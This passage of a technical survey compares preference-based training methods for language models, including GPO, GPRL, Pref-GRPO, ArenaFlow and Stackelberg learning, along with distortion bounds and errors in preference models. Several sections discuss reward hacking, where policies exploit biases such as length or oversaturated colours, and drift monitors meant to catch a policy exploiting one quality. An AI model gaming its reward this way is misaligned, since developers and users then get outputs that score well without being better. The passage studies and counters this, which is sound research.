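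Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that GPM may better recognise the value of comprehensive answers, which tend to be longer. A length correction can penalise useful detail, but their other results give this explanation little support. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, GPM again has the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons, but it has the higher length-controlled win rate in only four, none of them in the third round. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades each answer on its own out of 10, GPM scores higher in four of 12 pairings, all with the 2B preference models. The model with the longest answers scored 7.54, down from 8.03 before training.

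They also tried dividing the log-ratio in GPO's loss by the length of the response. After one round with the 2B preference models and GPT-4o-mini as judge, the length-controlled win rates were 45.55% with GPM and 45.51% with Bradley–Terry, compared with 55.66% and 53.15% for ordinary GPO. The change lowered both win rates by about eight to ten points and made the answers slightly longer. GPM was already ahead of Bradley–Terry with ordinary GPO in that round, so there was no deficit for the change to remove.

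GPO compares more favourably with SPPO, scoring higher in 10 of 12 pairings on both raw and length-controlled win rate. The exceptions are the third-round runs with 8B preference models. GPO's advantage may partly come from larger updates. When the win rate is near 50%, the log-odds change about four times as fast as the win rate, so with the same step size GPO's targets are about four times as large. Larger updates would also fit with GPO's early lead sometimes disappearing by the third round.

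### GPRL: a separate advantage for each plane

GPO adds up the scores from GPM's planes before it compares responses. Umer and colleagues argue that using a single total encourages reward hacking, because the policy can concentrate on whichever quality raises the total most easily. GPRL computes a separate advantage for each plane and then uses GRPO's policy update.

For each prompt, the current policy writes G = 8 responses, and a frozen GPM computes their vectors. Let s_l(y_i, y_j) be the score of y_i over y_j in plane l, before weighting. GPRL averages it over the other responses,

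ŝ_l(y_i) = (1/(G−1))·Σ_{j≠i} s_l(y_i, y_j),

and divides by the standard deviation of these averages within the group, σ_l:

A_l(y_i) = ŝ_l(y_i)/σ_l.

GPRL also subtracts the group mean, as GRPO does, but skew-symmetry already makes that mean zero. The advantage used in the update is the weighted sum

A(y_i) = Σ_l λ_l(x)·A_l(y_i).

If all responses tie in a plane, that plane contributes nothing.

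Suppose that a group has three responses and GPM has two planes with equal weights.

| Response | Plane 1 | Plane 2 | Sum | Sum after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1.70 |
| Z | −0.40 | −0.01 | −0.41 | −1.70 |

The scores in plane 1 are ten times as spread out as those in plane 2, so plane 1 dominates the ordinary sum and X comes first. After normalisation both planes count equally, and Y comes first because it does fairly well in both.

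Umer and colleagues describe weights λ_l(x) that adapt to the prompt, but their main experiments set every weight to 1 and disable the layer that computes them. These experiments therefore don't test prompt-dependent weights.

### Monitoring drift

GPRL also watches for a policy that starts to exploit one plane. It calculates each plane's share of the total variance in the average scores. At training step t these shares form a distribution α(t), and the drift is

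D(t) = KL(α(t)‖α(0)).

If three planes start with equal shares, the drift passes the default threshold of 0.2 when one plane's share reaches about 64%.

When drift exceeds the threshold, a controller multiplies the weight of each plane by (α_l(0)/α_l(t))^0.5 and rescales these multipliers to average 1. If the shares have moved from one third each to 70%, 15% and 15%, one step gives multipliers of 0.56, 1.22 and 1.22. The controller also raises the KL weight β by half, up to a maximum of 0.20. When drift falls below the threshold, both changes fade by 1% per step.

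Eight consecutive steps above the threshold raise β from its starting value of 0.01 to the ceiling, and returning takes about 300 steps. The controller could therefore work mainly by strongly restraining the policy. The ablations switch the two changes on and off together, so they can't show how much the reweighting contributes.

### GPRL's results

Umer and colleagues also start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They train for three epochs (passes through the prompts) and report these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

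| Method | 2B preference model | 8B preference model | Length, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward | 39.87 | 41.92 | 1,893 |
| GPRL, one plane | 39.92 | 44.21 | 1,738 |
| GPRL, two planes | 47.30 | 51.86 | 1,671 |
| GPRL, three planes | 51.08 | 56.51 | 1,600 |
| GPRL, four planes | 50.62 | 56.18 | 1,612 |
| GPRL, six planes | 49.81 | 55.74 | 1,648 |
| Three planes, one normalisation shared by all | 47.13 | 52.34 | 2,104 |
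| Three planes, no controller | 47.13 | 52.84 | 1,742 |

GPRL with three planes beats GRPO by 14.59 points with 8B preference models. Comparing them at the third epoch slightly favors GPRL, because GRPO had peaked earlier. Elsewhere the paper gives GRPO's score with the 8B reward as 43.18%, which would narrow the gap to 13.3 points, still too large to dismiss as noise.

The raw win rates are closer. GPRL reached 48.33% with the 8B GPM, compared with 40.51% for GRPO and 48.25% for the best GPO run. GPRL's answers were much shorter than that GPO run's, and many of GPO's wins came from the length of its answers.

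Normalising within each plane seems to limit length, because answers grew from 1,600 to 2,104 when all planes shared one normalisation. Training also cut responses off at 512 tokens, which may have discouraged long answers and is another sign that the reported lengths are in characters. GRPO's answers were slightly shorter than the starting model's, so growing length doesn't explain its weaker score.

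The comparison with SPPO and GPO is less direct than it might seem from the shared starting model. All eight AlpacaEval results that Umer and colleagues list for these two methods exactly match the third-round figures of Zhang and colleagues, including the lengths. These figures appear to be copied, so they don't replicate GPO's results or show how GPO performs under GPRL's training conditions.

On MT-Bench, by contrast, the two papers' results conflict. Zhang and colleagues report 8.26 for GPO with the 8B Bradley–Terry reward and 7.54 with the 8B GPM, while Umer and colleagues report 7.87 and 8.03. The ranking of the two reward models reverses, and each score differs by 0.4 to 0.5 between the papers. These differences are larger than GPRL's lead over the best competitor on this benchmark, which is 0.21 (8.33 against 8.12).

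The methods differ even less on Arena-Hard v2, a set of 500 difficult prompts. GPRL wins 1.3% of its comparisons and every competitor wins between 0.8% and 1.0%, so its lead over the best competitor amounts to one or two prompts. On WildBench, which uses 1,024 requests from real users, GPRL scores 37.98 out of 100 and SimPO scores 37.05. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy and averages log-probabilities over the length of the response.

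SimPO is also the strongest competitor on AlpacaEval, where it reached 44.70% without a separate reward model. Starting from the stronger Gemma-2-9B-it, GPRL reached 74.31% and Umer and colleagues cite 72.4% for SimPO, a lead of 1.9 points for GPRL compared with 11.8 on the older Llama model. SimPO's Gemma result used training data labelled by a different reward model, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

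### Does the controller prevent decline?

The length-controlled win rates over five epochs give the best evidence for the controller.

| Epoch | 2B GPM, no controller | 2B GPM, with controller | 8B GPM, no controller | 8B GPM, with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.39 | 45.62 | 49.74 | 49.83 |
| 2 | 48.62 | 48.93 | 55.92 | 53.96 |
| 3 | 47.13 | 51.08 | 52.84 | 56.51 |
| 4 | 43.85 | 50.81 | 51.46 | 56.84 |
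| 5 | 39.27 | 50.18 | 47.82 | 56.47 |

By the fifth epoch, runs with the controller score 10.9 points higher than runs without it with the 2B GPM, and 8.7 points higher with the 8B GPM. Scores decline without the controller, so GPM's separate planes and normalisation don't prevent over-optimisation by themselves.

The controller raises the best score much less, from 55.92% to 56.84% with the 8B GPM. Stopping after two epochs without the controller would recover most of the benefit, but developers would need a way to know when to stop.

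The gap at the third epoch is harder to explain because, without the controller, drift ended that epoch below the threshold of 0.2, at 0.18 for the 2B GPM and 0.11 for the 8B GPM. If drift had stayed below the threshold throughout, a controller that acts only above it would have changed nothing. Yet the runs with the controller scored 3.95 points higher with the 2B GPM and 3.67 points higher with the 8B GPM.

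Drift may have crossed the threshold briefly during training. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since the tables give only one result for each setting and don't show how much results vary across repeated runs. At the second epoch, the 8B run without the controller scored 1.96 points higher than the run with it, with drift at only 0.04. If the controller had not yet acted, both runs had used the same algorithm up to that point, and chance alone can produce a difference of about two points.

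### Do general preferences explain the gain?

Umer and colleagues credit GPRL's improvement from 44.21% to 56.51% to the additional planes. This comparison doesn't test whether representing intransitive preferences helps, because a single plane can already represent a cycle, as in the earlier example of three responses spaced 120 degrees apart. The paper describes GPRL with one plane as GRPO with a Bradley–Terry-style reward, but a single plane reduces to Bradley–Terry only if the vectors take a special form, which GPM's unit-length vectors don't have.

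Adding planes also activates other parts of GPRL. With one plane, that plane's share of the variance is always 100%, so drift is always zero, the controller never acts, and separate normalisation has no effect. Going from one plane to three adds 12.3 points. Removing the controller loses 3.7 of those points, and normalising the planes together loses 4.2. These losses may overlap, so adding them could overstate their combined effect, but they suggest that a good part of the gain comes from how GPRL combines the planes.

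A more informative control would be to train several Bradley–Terry rewards for different qualities, normalise each within the group and apply the same controller. Each of these rewards is transitive, so if this version matched GPRL, the benefit would come from balancing several qualities rather than from modelling cyclic preferences.

The paper's theoretical argument against reward hacking is inconclusive. Proposition 2 states that a policy that gains in one plane and loses in all the others has a lower total advantage if the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain. But the total advantage is the weighted sum of these gains and losses, so the conclusion only restates the assumption. The proposition doesn't show how often this condition holds in training.

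Umer and colleagues contrast this with a scalar reward that ranks the exploiting policy higher, in which case GRPO would reinforce that policy. This comparison depends on the scalar reward already being wrong. A scalar reward that added up the same qualities with the same weights would reject the policy under the same condition. GPRL also ends up with one number per response in each group.

### How normalisation changes the preferences

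Normalising each plane can reverse GPM's own preferences. Suppose that a group contains four copies of response y and four of response z. In every plane, the averages for y and z are equal and opposite, so normalisation turns them into +1 and −1, whatever the size of the original difference. If the planes have equal weights, the response that is ahead in more planes gets the higher total, even when GPM prefers the other response because of a large difference in a single plane.

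With three planes, y might beat z by 0.90 in one and lose by 0.05 in each of the others, so GPM's total score for y over z is 0.80. At the temperature of 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues used, this means more than 99.9% of judges prefer y. But GPRL gives y an advantage of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and makes z more likely. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium of GPM's score game would always produce y, so GPRL pushes the policy away from that equilibrium.

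This is also how normalisation protects against hacking. If the plane that produced the large score of 0.90 mostly tracked verbosity, it would be better for the other planes to outweigh it. The method works well when the planes correspond to qualities that deserve roughly equal influence, and badly when one plane accounts for most of what judges care about.

GPM's training doesn't guarantee a suitable division of scores among the planes, since rotating the vectors between equally weighted planes leaves every total score unchanged. One such rotation would split the score of 0.80 evenly, with about 0.27 in each plane. GPRL would then favour y in every plane. Two GPMs with identical preferences can therefore train the policy in opposite directions if they divide their scores differently.

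Normalisation also makes the payoffs in GPRL's preference game change as the policy changes. For a given group, it is equivalent to scoring pairs with weights λ_l/σ_l, and σ_l depends on the policy's current responses. If the responses become nearly identical in some plane, σ_l approaches zero and small errors in their scores produce full-sized advantages. The convergence theorems for self-play don't apply because they assume fixed payoffs. Umer and colleagues don't prove convergence to an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that the controller has no convergence guarantee and can oscillate.

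### Win rates and tournaments as rewards

A simpler way to use comparisons in online reinforcement learning is to compare each response with others in its group and turn the results into a reward for GRPO. This needs only a judge that compares two responses, not vectors or planes.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) does this for models that generate images from text. Reward models often give similar images nearly equal scores, and GRPO then divides by a small standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences. The policy may learn to exploit a bias in the reward model, such as one towards oversaturated colours. *Pref-GRPO* replaces the scores with each image's win rate against the others in its group.

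Win rates limit the influence of an outlier. If one of eight images scores far above the other seven, which score equally, its GRPO advantage is 2.65. If win rates rank all eight images in a clear order, the best image has an advantage of 1.53, however large its lead. But a judge with the same bias toward saturated colours would still rank the oversaturated image first. Win rates also discard the difference between a narrow lead and a large one, which is sometimes useful information.

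*ArenaRL* (2026) applies the idea to agents, whose responses are long sequences of reasoning and actions. In its round-robin version, every attempt is compared with every other, and the attempts are ranked by win rate. This takes 120 comparisons for 16 attempts, and the number grows too quickly for online training with large groups. *ArenaRL* therefore tests five tournament formats, using the round robin as the standard for judging those that need fewer comparisons.

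*ArenaFlow* (2026) ranks attempts with a knockout tournament. It seeds the draw by first comparing the attempts with an anchor, which is generated by always choosing the most likely token. The attempt with rank R among N, counting from zero, receives a reward of 1 − R/(N−1), which the method then normalises as GRPO does. A knockout among eight attempts needs seven matches, not counting the seeding comparisons.

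A knockout needs fewer comparisons than a round robin, but it handles cyclic preferences worse. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a round robin gives all three attempts the same win rate. In a three-way knockout, whichever attempt sits out the first match wins. The ranking therefore depends on the draw, yet the policy is updated as if it reflected a real difference in quality.

At least one developer has used pairwise verdicts to train a large released model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active at a time. Part of its training uses GRPO with rewards from a judge that compares each response with an anchor response. This requires one comparison per response, or two if the judge sees both orders. Because the anchor is fixed, each response gets a single number, so the rewards cannot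 represent cyclic preferences.

Reflection AI found that these comparative verdicts worked better than scoring each response separately. They also worked better than the judge's preference logits, which are closer to the preference scores that GPO and GPRL use. The recipe includes a length penalty, and an earlier version of the recipe collapsed during training.

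## Is the equilibrium the right goal?

A von Neumann winner never loses a vote on average against any other policy, but users may want more from a model than that. It can give different answers to the same prompt at random, and votes reveal little about how much each person cares about the outcome. The guarantee also depends on the preference model being correct. In practice this is the most serious difficulty, because training pushes the policy towards responses that the preference model overrates.

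### Different answers to the same prompt

If no response beats all the others and there are no ties, the equilibrium policy has to choose at random. Pásztor and colleagues object that this is undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. Two customers in the same situation who ask a company's assistant the same question could get different advice.

Shi and colleagues see the randomness as an advantage. Without a Condorcet winner, people's preferences are divided, and a policy that always gave one answer would hide the division. Language models also usually sample their responses, and a KL penalty keeps any policy somewhat random. A developer could always serve the equilibrium's most common response, but doing so would lose the guarantee. In the earlier cycle with majorities of 90%, 60% and 60%, another response beats the most common one with 60% of the vote.

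The problem with this defence is that the equilibrium randomises because of cycles, and disagreement alone doesn't create a cycle. If 51% of judges prefer one of two responses, the unpenalised equilibrium always produces it, and the other 49% never get the one they prefer. Even when three groups of unequal size form a Condorcet cycle and the equilibrium does randomise, its probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups.

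| Group's ranking, best first | Share of judges | Equilibrium probability of its first choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45% | 50% |
| B, C, A | 30% | 10% |
| C, A, B | 25% | 40% |

More people rank B first than rank C first, but B appears only a quarter as often as C. This is because each response's probability depends on the margin between the other two, and C beats A by only 55% to 45%. Everyone also draws from the same lottery, so members of the largest group get C, their last choice, 40% of the time.

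### Would a different payoff help?

Randomness also arises with payoffs other than win rates. Both win rates and log-odds keep the equilibrium inside the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. Shi and colleagues prove that any payoff Ψ with this property also produces a mixture whenever there is no Condorcet winner, provided Ψ is continuous at an even split.

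Some other payoffs select a single response instead of the mixture, but that response can be a bad one. Suppose a response with a majority scores its margin above 50%, while a response without one loses three times its shortfall below 50%. Let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by 90% to 10%, and let all three beat a fourth response, D, by 51% to 49%. A policy that always produces D never loses more than 0.03. An even mixture of A, B and C loses 0.27 on average against any of the three, because a 90% to 10% defeat loses 1.2 while a win by the same margin scores only 0.4. The safest policy therefore always produces D, even though D loses to every other response.

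Keeping the Smith set also requires P(y≻y') and P(y'≻y) to sum to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee this. GPM guarantees it, and so does a model that reads both responses together if developers average its output over both orders.

A more demanding goal is preference matching, which asks the policy to reproduce the population's preferences in proportion. Under Bradley–Terry, the target is

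π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y')),

with the sum taken over all responses. If there are only two responses and 51% of judges prefer the first, the policy should produce it 51% of the time. Win-rate and log-odds payoffs both miss this target. Unless two responses tie for the highest reward, there is a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium always produces it.

Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth function Ψ of the preference probability makes the target the only equilibrium for every possible target. Their proof covers payoffs between two different responses that are any smooth function of the ratio of the responses' target probabilities, which under Bradley–Terry equals the odds that one beats the other. The payoff for two identical responses is a constant. The result assumes that neither the function nor the constant depends on the number of possible responses, n.

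Suppose the first player's payoff is n − 1 when the two responses are identical and minus the odds of losing otherwise, where n is the number of texts the model could write. If the first player plays the target policy, its average payoff is zero whatever the opponent produces, and the target is the equilibrium. But the payoff depends on n, which is far too large for this design to be practical.

The impossibility result concerns games without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, log-odds payoffs can match preferences exactly. Under Bradley–Terry, the score game has the same solution as RLHF, π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. This solution is the target policy if β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform.

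However, a uniform distribution over all possible texts would be almost entirely gibberish, which is a problem for the preference-matching target. If a good answer has a reward 10 higher than gibberish, the target makes it about 22,000 times as likely as any particular meaningless text. But there are vastly more than 22,000 meaningless texts, so together they would get nearly all the probability. Preference matching therefore makes sense only over a limited set of reasonable responses, which someone has to choose.

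### Letting one policy move first

Pásztor and colleagues change the order of play instead of the payoff. Their Stackelberg learning from human feedback takes its name from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves before another. A Leader policy π writes a response y. A Follower policy ω sees that response and writes y' in reply. The objective is

max over π, min over ω: E_{y∼π}[E_{y'∼ω(·|y)}[P(y≻y')] + β_F·KL(ω‖ω_ref)] − β_L·KL(π‖π_ref),

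where β_L and β_F are the two players' KL weights and the Follower's divergence is measured after it has seen y.

Without the penalties, the Follower picks the response that does best against the Leader's response y, and the Leader picks the response with the best worst-case result. Randomising doesn't help the Leader, because the Follower receives the Leader's chosen response as input. In the population with shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, A's worst result is 45% of the vote, against C. B's worst is 30%, against A, and C's is 25%, against B. The Leader therefore always produces A, and the Follower replies with C.

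The Leader's choice depends only on which group is largest. If the two largest groups have shares of 34% and 33%, a shift of just over half a percentage point from the larger to the smaller changes the answer everyone gets first. Munos and colleagues criticised reward maximisation for this kind of jump.

The Leader can also choose a response outside the Smith set. In the example with a fourth response, D wins at least 49% of comparisons against any other response, while A, B and C each win only 10% against their worst opponent. The Leader therefore always produces D, as the policy with the lopsided payoff did. The Follower can then answer with something better, so the method makes most sense when users see both responses.

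Pásztor and colleagues do intend users to see more than one answer. People can often reject an answer and ask for another, which the Follower provides. Suppose the three groups in the cycle are equally large and a user wants A. Drawing repeatedly from the Nash equilibrium produces A within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. With the Leader and Follower, the figures are 67% and 100%, because the Follower moves around the cycle without repeating an answer.

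Any method that avoids repeating an answer would do equally well in this example. The Follower also doesn't help a minority when there is a Condorcet winner. If the Leader produces the winner, every other response loses to it, so the Follower's best reply is to produce the winner again.

The sequential game is easier to solve than the simultaneous one because the best reply to a given response stays the same while the Leader learns, which keeps the two players from cycling. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, prove that with exact updates and both KL penalties, the last policies of both players converge linearly to the unique equilibrium. Pásztor and colleagues had guaranteed convergence only for averages.

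The formula that Formenti and colleagues derive for the Leader has a familiar form. Applied to preferences, it is the RLHF optimum with KL weight β_L and the reward

R(y) = −β_F·log E_{y'∼ω_ref(·|y)}[exp(P(y'≻y)/β_F)].

For large β_F this approaches the average win rate of y against the Follower's reference policy, minus 1, and for small β_F it approaches the worst win rate, minus 1. So the Leader again maximises a single number for each response. This number measures something different from a fitted Bradley–Terry reward, but only the Follower's policy can represent a preference cycle.

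In their main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to play both roles. When it plays the Follower, its prompt includes the first answer and a request to improve it. They compared it with Nash-MD and with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that represents RLHF here. The table gives the average preference for each row over each column.

| | Starting model | RLOO | Nash-MD | Leader |
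|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – | 49.7% |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | – |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

The Leader and Nash-MD are practically tied. The Follower does better, but it has an extra attempt and a draft to improve. The extra attempt alone isn't enough, since Nash-MD's revisions of its own answers beat the originals in only 49.3% of comparisons. Training a model to revise evidently helps. However, the preference model judged these comparisons, so the results are better evidence of how well each method scores with that model than of what people would prefer.

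A larger experiment started from an 8B instruction-tuned Tulu 3 model and used GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower, compared with 33.4% for a public DPO model trained from the same checkpoint. The DPO model had the highest raw win rate, at 40.2% against 34.5% for the Follower. On IFEval, which uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions, the Follower scored 61.9%, below both the starting model's 67.5% and the Leader's 71.7%. The Follower's second answer therefore appealed more to the judge than the Leader's first answer but followed explicit instructions less often. The experiment had no Nash baseline, so it doesn't show whether moving first is better than playing simultaneously at this scale.

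### How much people care

A vote counts the same whether the voter cares a great deal or hardly at all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can cost. Each user has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to y' with probability

σ(γ·(u(y) − u(y'))).

The constant γ determines how reliably users choose the response with higher utility. (The paper calls it β, but it is not the KL weight.) At γ = 4.6, users prefer a response with utility 1 to one with utility 0 in 99% of comparisons.

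The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the achievable average utility.

Votes carry some information about strength of feeling in this model. People who barely care choose almost at random, so their votes largely cancel out, but not completely. Suppose 19% of users have utility 1 for a response X and 0 for every other response, while the other 81% have utility 0 for X and 0.1 for every other response. At γ = 4.6, each member of the majority votes against X only 61% of the time, and X ties with every other response even though its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08. If each user votes only once, no method can tell X from the rest, because every pair of responses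 splits the vote evenly.

By making the majority's preference weaker still, Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

d(γ) = (γ/2)·(1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

when there are many responses. The equilibrium of the win-rate game achieves exactly this value, so in the worst case nothing does better.

The proof for the equilibrium is short. Write U for average utility. The logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens out on either side, which gives the inequality

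P(y≻y') − 1/2 ≤ (γ/4)·U(y) − (σ(γ) − 1/2)·U(y').

When y is drawn from the equilibrium policy and y' from the policy with the highest average utility, y wins at least half the time. The left side therefore averages at least zero, so the right side does too. It follows that the ratio of the highest average utility to the equilibrium policy's average utility is at most (γ/4)/(σ(γ) − 1/2), which equals d(γ).

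The argument still works if both players must stay within a KL divergence limit from the reference policy. For the usual KL penalty, it shows that the equilibrium policy has at least 1/d(γ) of the average utility of any policy that is at least as close to the reference policy.

Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's guarantee is worse than the equilibrium's. Without a KL limit, RLHF selects the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is always more than d(γ) when there are at least three responses, and never exceeds d(γ)². For large γ, the distortion is at least about γ, twice the equilibrium's value. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this setting and has the same distortion.

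| γ | Preference for utility 1 over utility 0 | Distortion of the equilibrium | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. The construction uses three responses and two groups of users, here with γ = 4.6.

| Share of users | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
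|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Z is clearly best, and X beats Y with 70% of the vote. Against Z, however, Y gets 4.9% of the vote and X gets 4.6%. If Z makes up more than about 98% of the sampled responses, nearly all comparisons involve Z, and the fitted reward ranks Y above X. This does no harm if the policy can produce Z. But if the reference policy almost never produces Z and the KL limit keeps it rare, RLHF favours Y, which has less than a fifth of X's average utility, while the equilibrium favours X. At γ = 10, a similar population makes the ratio of X's average utility to Y's more than 600, and Gölz and colleagues prove that this ratio grows exponentially with γ. If developers choose the two responses in each pair together instead of independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

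The exponential result depends on collecting comparisons from a distribution very different from the reference policy. Developers usually sample them from the instruction-tuned model, which is also the reference policy, so the largest numbers don't describe ordinary practice. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy.

A better worst case also doesn't mean a better result for every population. Take γ = 10 and these utilities:

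| Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A beats B with 57% of the vote and C with 59%, so the unpenalised equilibrium always produces A, which has an average utility of 0.24. B beats C with 84% and has the highest Borda score, so RLHF with evenly sampled pairs and no penalty produces B, which has an average utility of 0.46. Here the Borda score reflects strength of preference that the comparison between A and B does not.

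The equilibrium theorem uses win rates as payoffs. With log-odds as payoffs, the same proof gives a weaker limit of d(γ)², because log-odds can magnify a large margin by up to d(γ) times as much as a small one. If there is a Condorcet winner and no penalty, the two games have the same equilibrium, so the stronger limit applies to both. In a cycle at γ = 4.6, the proof guarantees a limit of only 5.50 for log-odds, compared with 2.34 for win rates.

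All these limits grow with γ, so they depend on how randomly people choose when their preferences are weak. If people with weak preferences vote consistently, γ is large and even the best guarantee is poor. A better voting rule can't fix this when each user votes once, but more information might help, such as the response times discussed earlier.

### Errors in the preference model

All these arguments treat P(y≻y') as known. In practice, training uses a learned preference model, and the policy learns to produce whatever responses that model overrates. As noted earlier, the equilibrium can switch to a different response when the model gets one close majority wrong. It is worse if the model predicts that 51% of judges prefer some bad answer to each of the others, because the unpenalised equilibrium then always produces that answer. GPM represents each response with a single vector in all its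 comparisons, so one badly placed vector could have this effect.

Formenti and colleagues look for errors using the same tendency. They trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts from UltraFeedback. Each was a simplified GPM with 16 numbers per response, built on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied all the labels and was the standard of correctness.

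When the five models disagree about a pair, some of them must be wrong about the preference probability. The method sets up a Stackelberg game whose payoff is the variance of the five predicted probabilities. The Leader writes a response and tries to lower the variance, while the Follower writes an alternative and tries to raise it. Developers can then send the pairs with high variance to human judges.

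Variance was a moderately good guide to errors. On new prompts, the average prediction of the five models picked the wrong response in 24.3% of pairs. The error rate was 8.0% in the tenth of pairs with the lowest variance and 40.6% in the tenth with the highest. The closeness of the average prediction to 50% was a better guide, with an error rate of 47.5% in the tenth of pairs closest to 50%. But that measure would not work as a payoff, because the Follower could maximise it by copying the Leader's response.

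Training the two policies increased the disagreement. Formenti and colleagues set a threshold that 10% of the policies' pairs exceeded before training, and 33.7% exceeded it afterward. The share of all pairs that exceeded the threshold and that the preference models misjudged rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. When they counted only errors on which the judge favored the same response in more than 80% of its repeated verdicts, the share rose from 2.6% to 7.0%.

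These figures count errors per generated pair, but human labels cost much more than generating pairs. Among the trained policies' high-variance pairs, 29.7% were errors. For the untrained policies, roughly 10% of all pairs were high-variance and 4.4% were high-variance errors, which implies an error rate of about 44% among the high-variance pairs. Labelling the untrained policies' high-variance pairs would therefore have found more errors per label, although it would have required generating more pairs. The trained policies also produced fewer errors overall, 19.4% against 34.3%. Formenti and colleagues didn't retrain the preference models on the errors they found, and they leave open whether this would make the models more robust.

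The same paper provides a rare comparison of Stackelberg and Nash training using a judge that wasn't the training signal for either. On 500 prompts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash preferred the Stackelberg Leader of Pásztor and colleagues to the Nash-MD policy 54.9% of the time. A Leader trained only to avoid disagreement was also preferred to the Nash-MD policy 54.9% of the time, and the judge was almost evenly split between the two Leaders. The second Leader did surprisingly well for a policy never trained to be preferred. This may be because it stayed close to a competent starting model, but the comparison didn't include that model, so we can't tell whether any of the three methods improved on it.

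### Do pairwise signals reduce reward hacking?

Formenti and colleagues argue that general preference models may be easier to exploit than reward models, because they have more to learn from the same labels. Suppose each of K responses has a reward r, P(y≻y') = 1/2 + r(y) − r(y'), and each pair receives n labels. A reward model can estimate a response's reward from all K − 1 pairs that include it, while a pairwise model, which learns each pair separately, has only n labels for each. The upper limit on the pairwise model's largest error exceeds the reward model's by a factor that grows roughly as √K. With 100 responses and 100 labels per pair, the limits at 95% confidence are 4 percentage points for the reward model and 25 for the pairwise model.

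This compares two upper limits in an idealised case and favours the reward model by assuming that rewards fit the preferences. When they don't, more labels won't remove the reward model's error. In the earlier example with preferences of 55%, 55% and 95%, the Bradley–Terry fit was wrong by 16 percentage points on every pair, even with unlimited data. Real preference models don't learn each pair separately either. GPM represents each response with only a few numbers, so it shares information across comparisons much as a reward model does.

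A pairwise model can remove the errors caused by forcing preferences into a reward, but with too little data it can make larger errors elsewhere. Biases in the labels can affect both pairwise and reward models. If judges favour longer answers, a good preference model learns to favour them too, and a policy can always gain by writing more than its opponent. Self-play doesn't remove this incentive, because the opponent's answers also get longer.

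In the experiments described earlier, training with GPM produced longer answers than training with a Bradley–Terry reward, and GPRL's scores declined without its drift monitor. In these cases, pairwise signals seem to have changed where reward hacking occurs without reducing it. Developers still need fresh human comparisons of the trained policy's own responses, because its preference model is most likely to overrate those.
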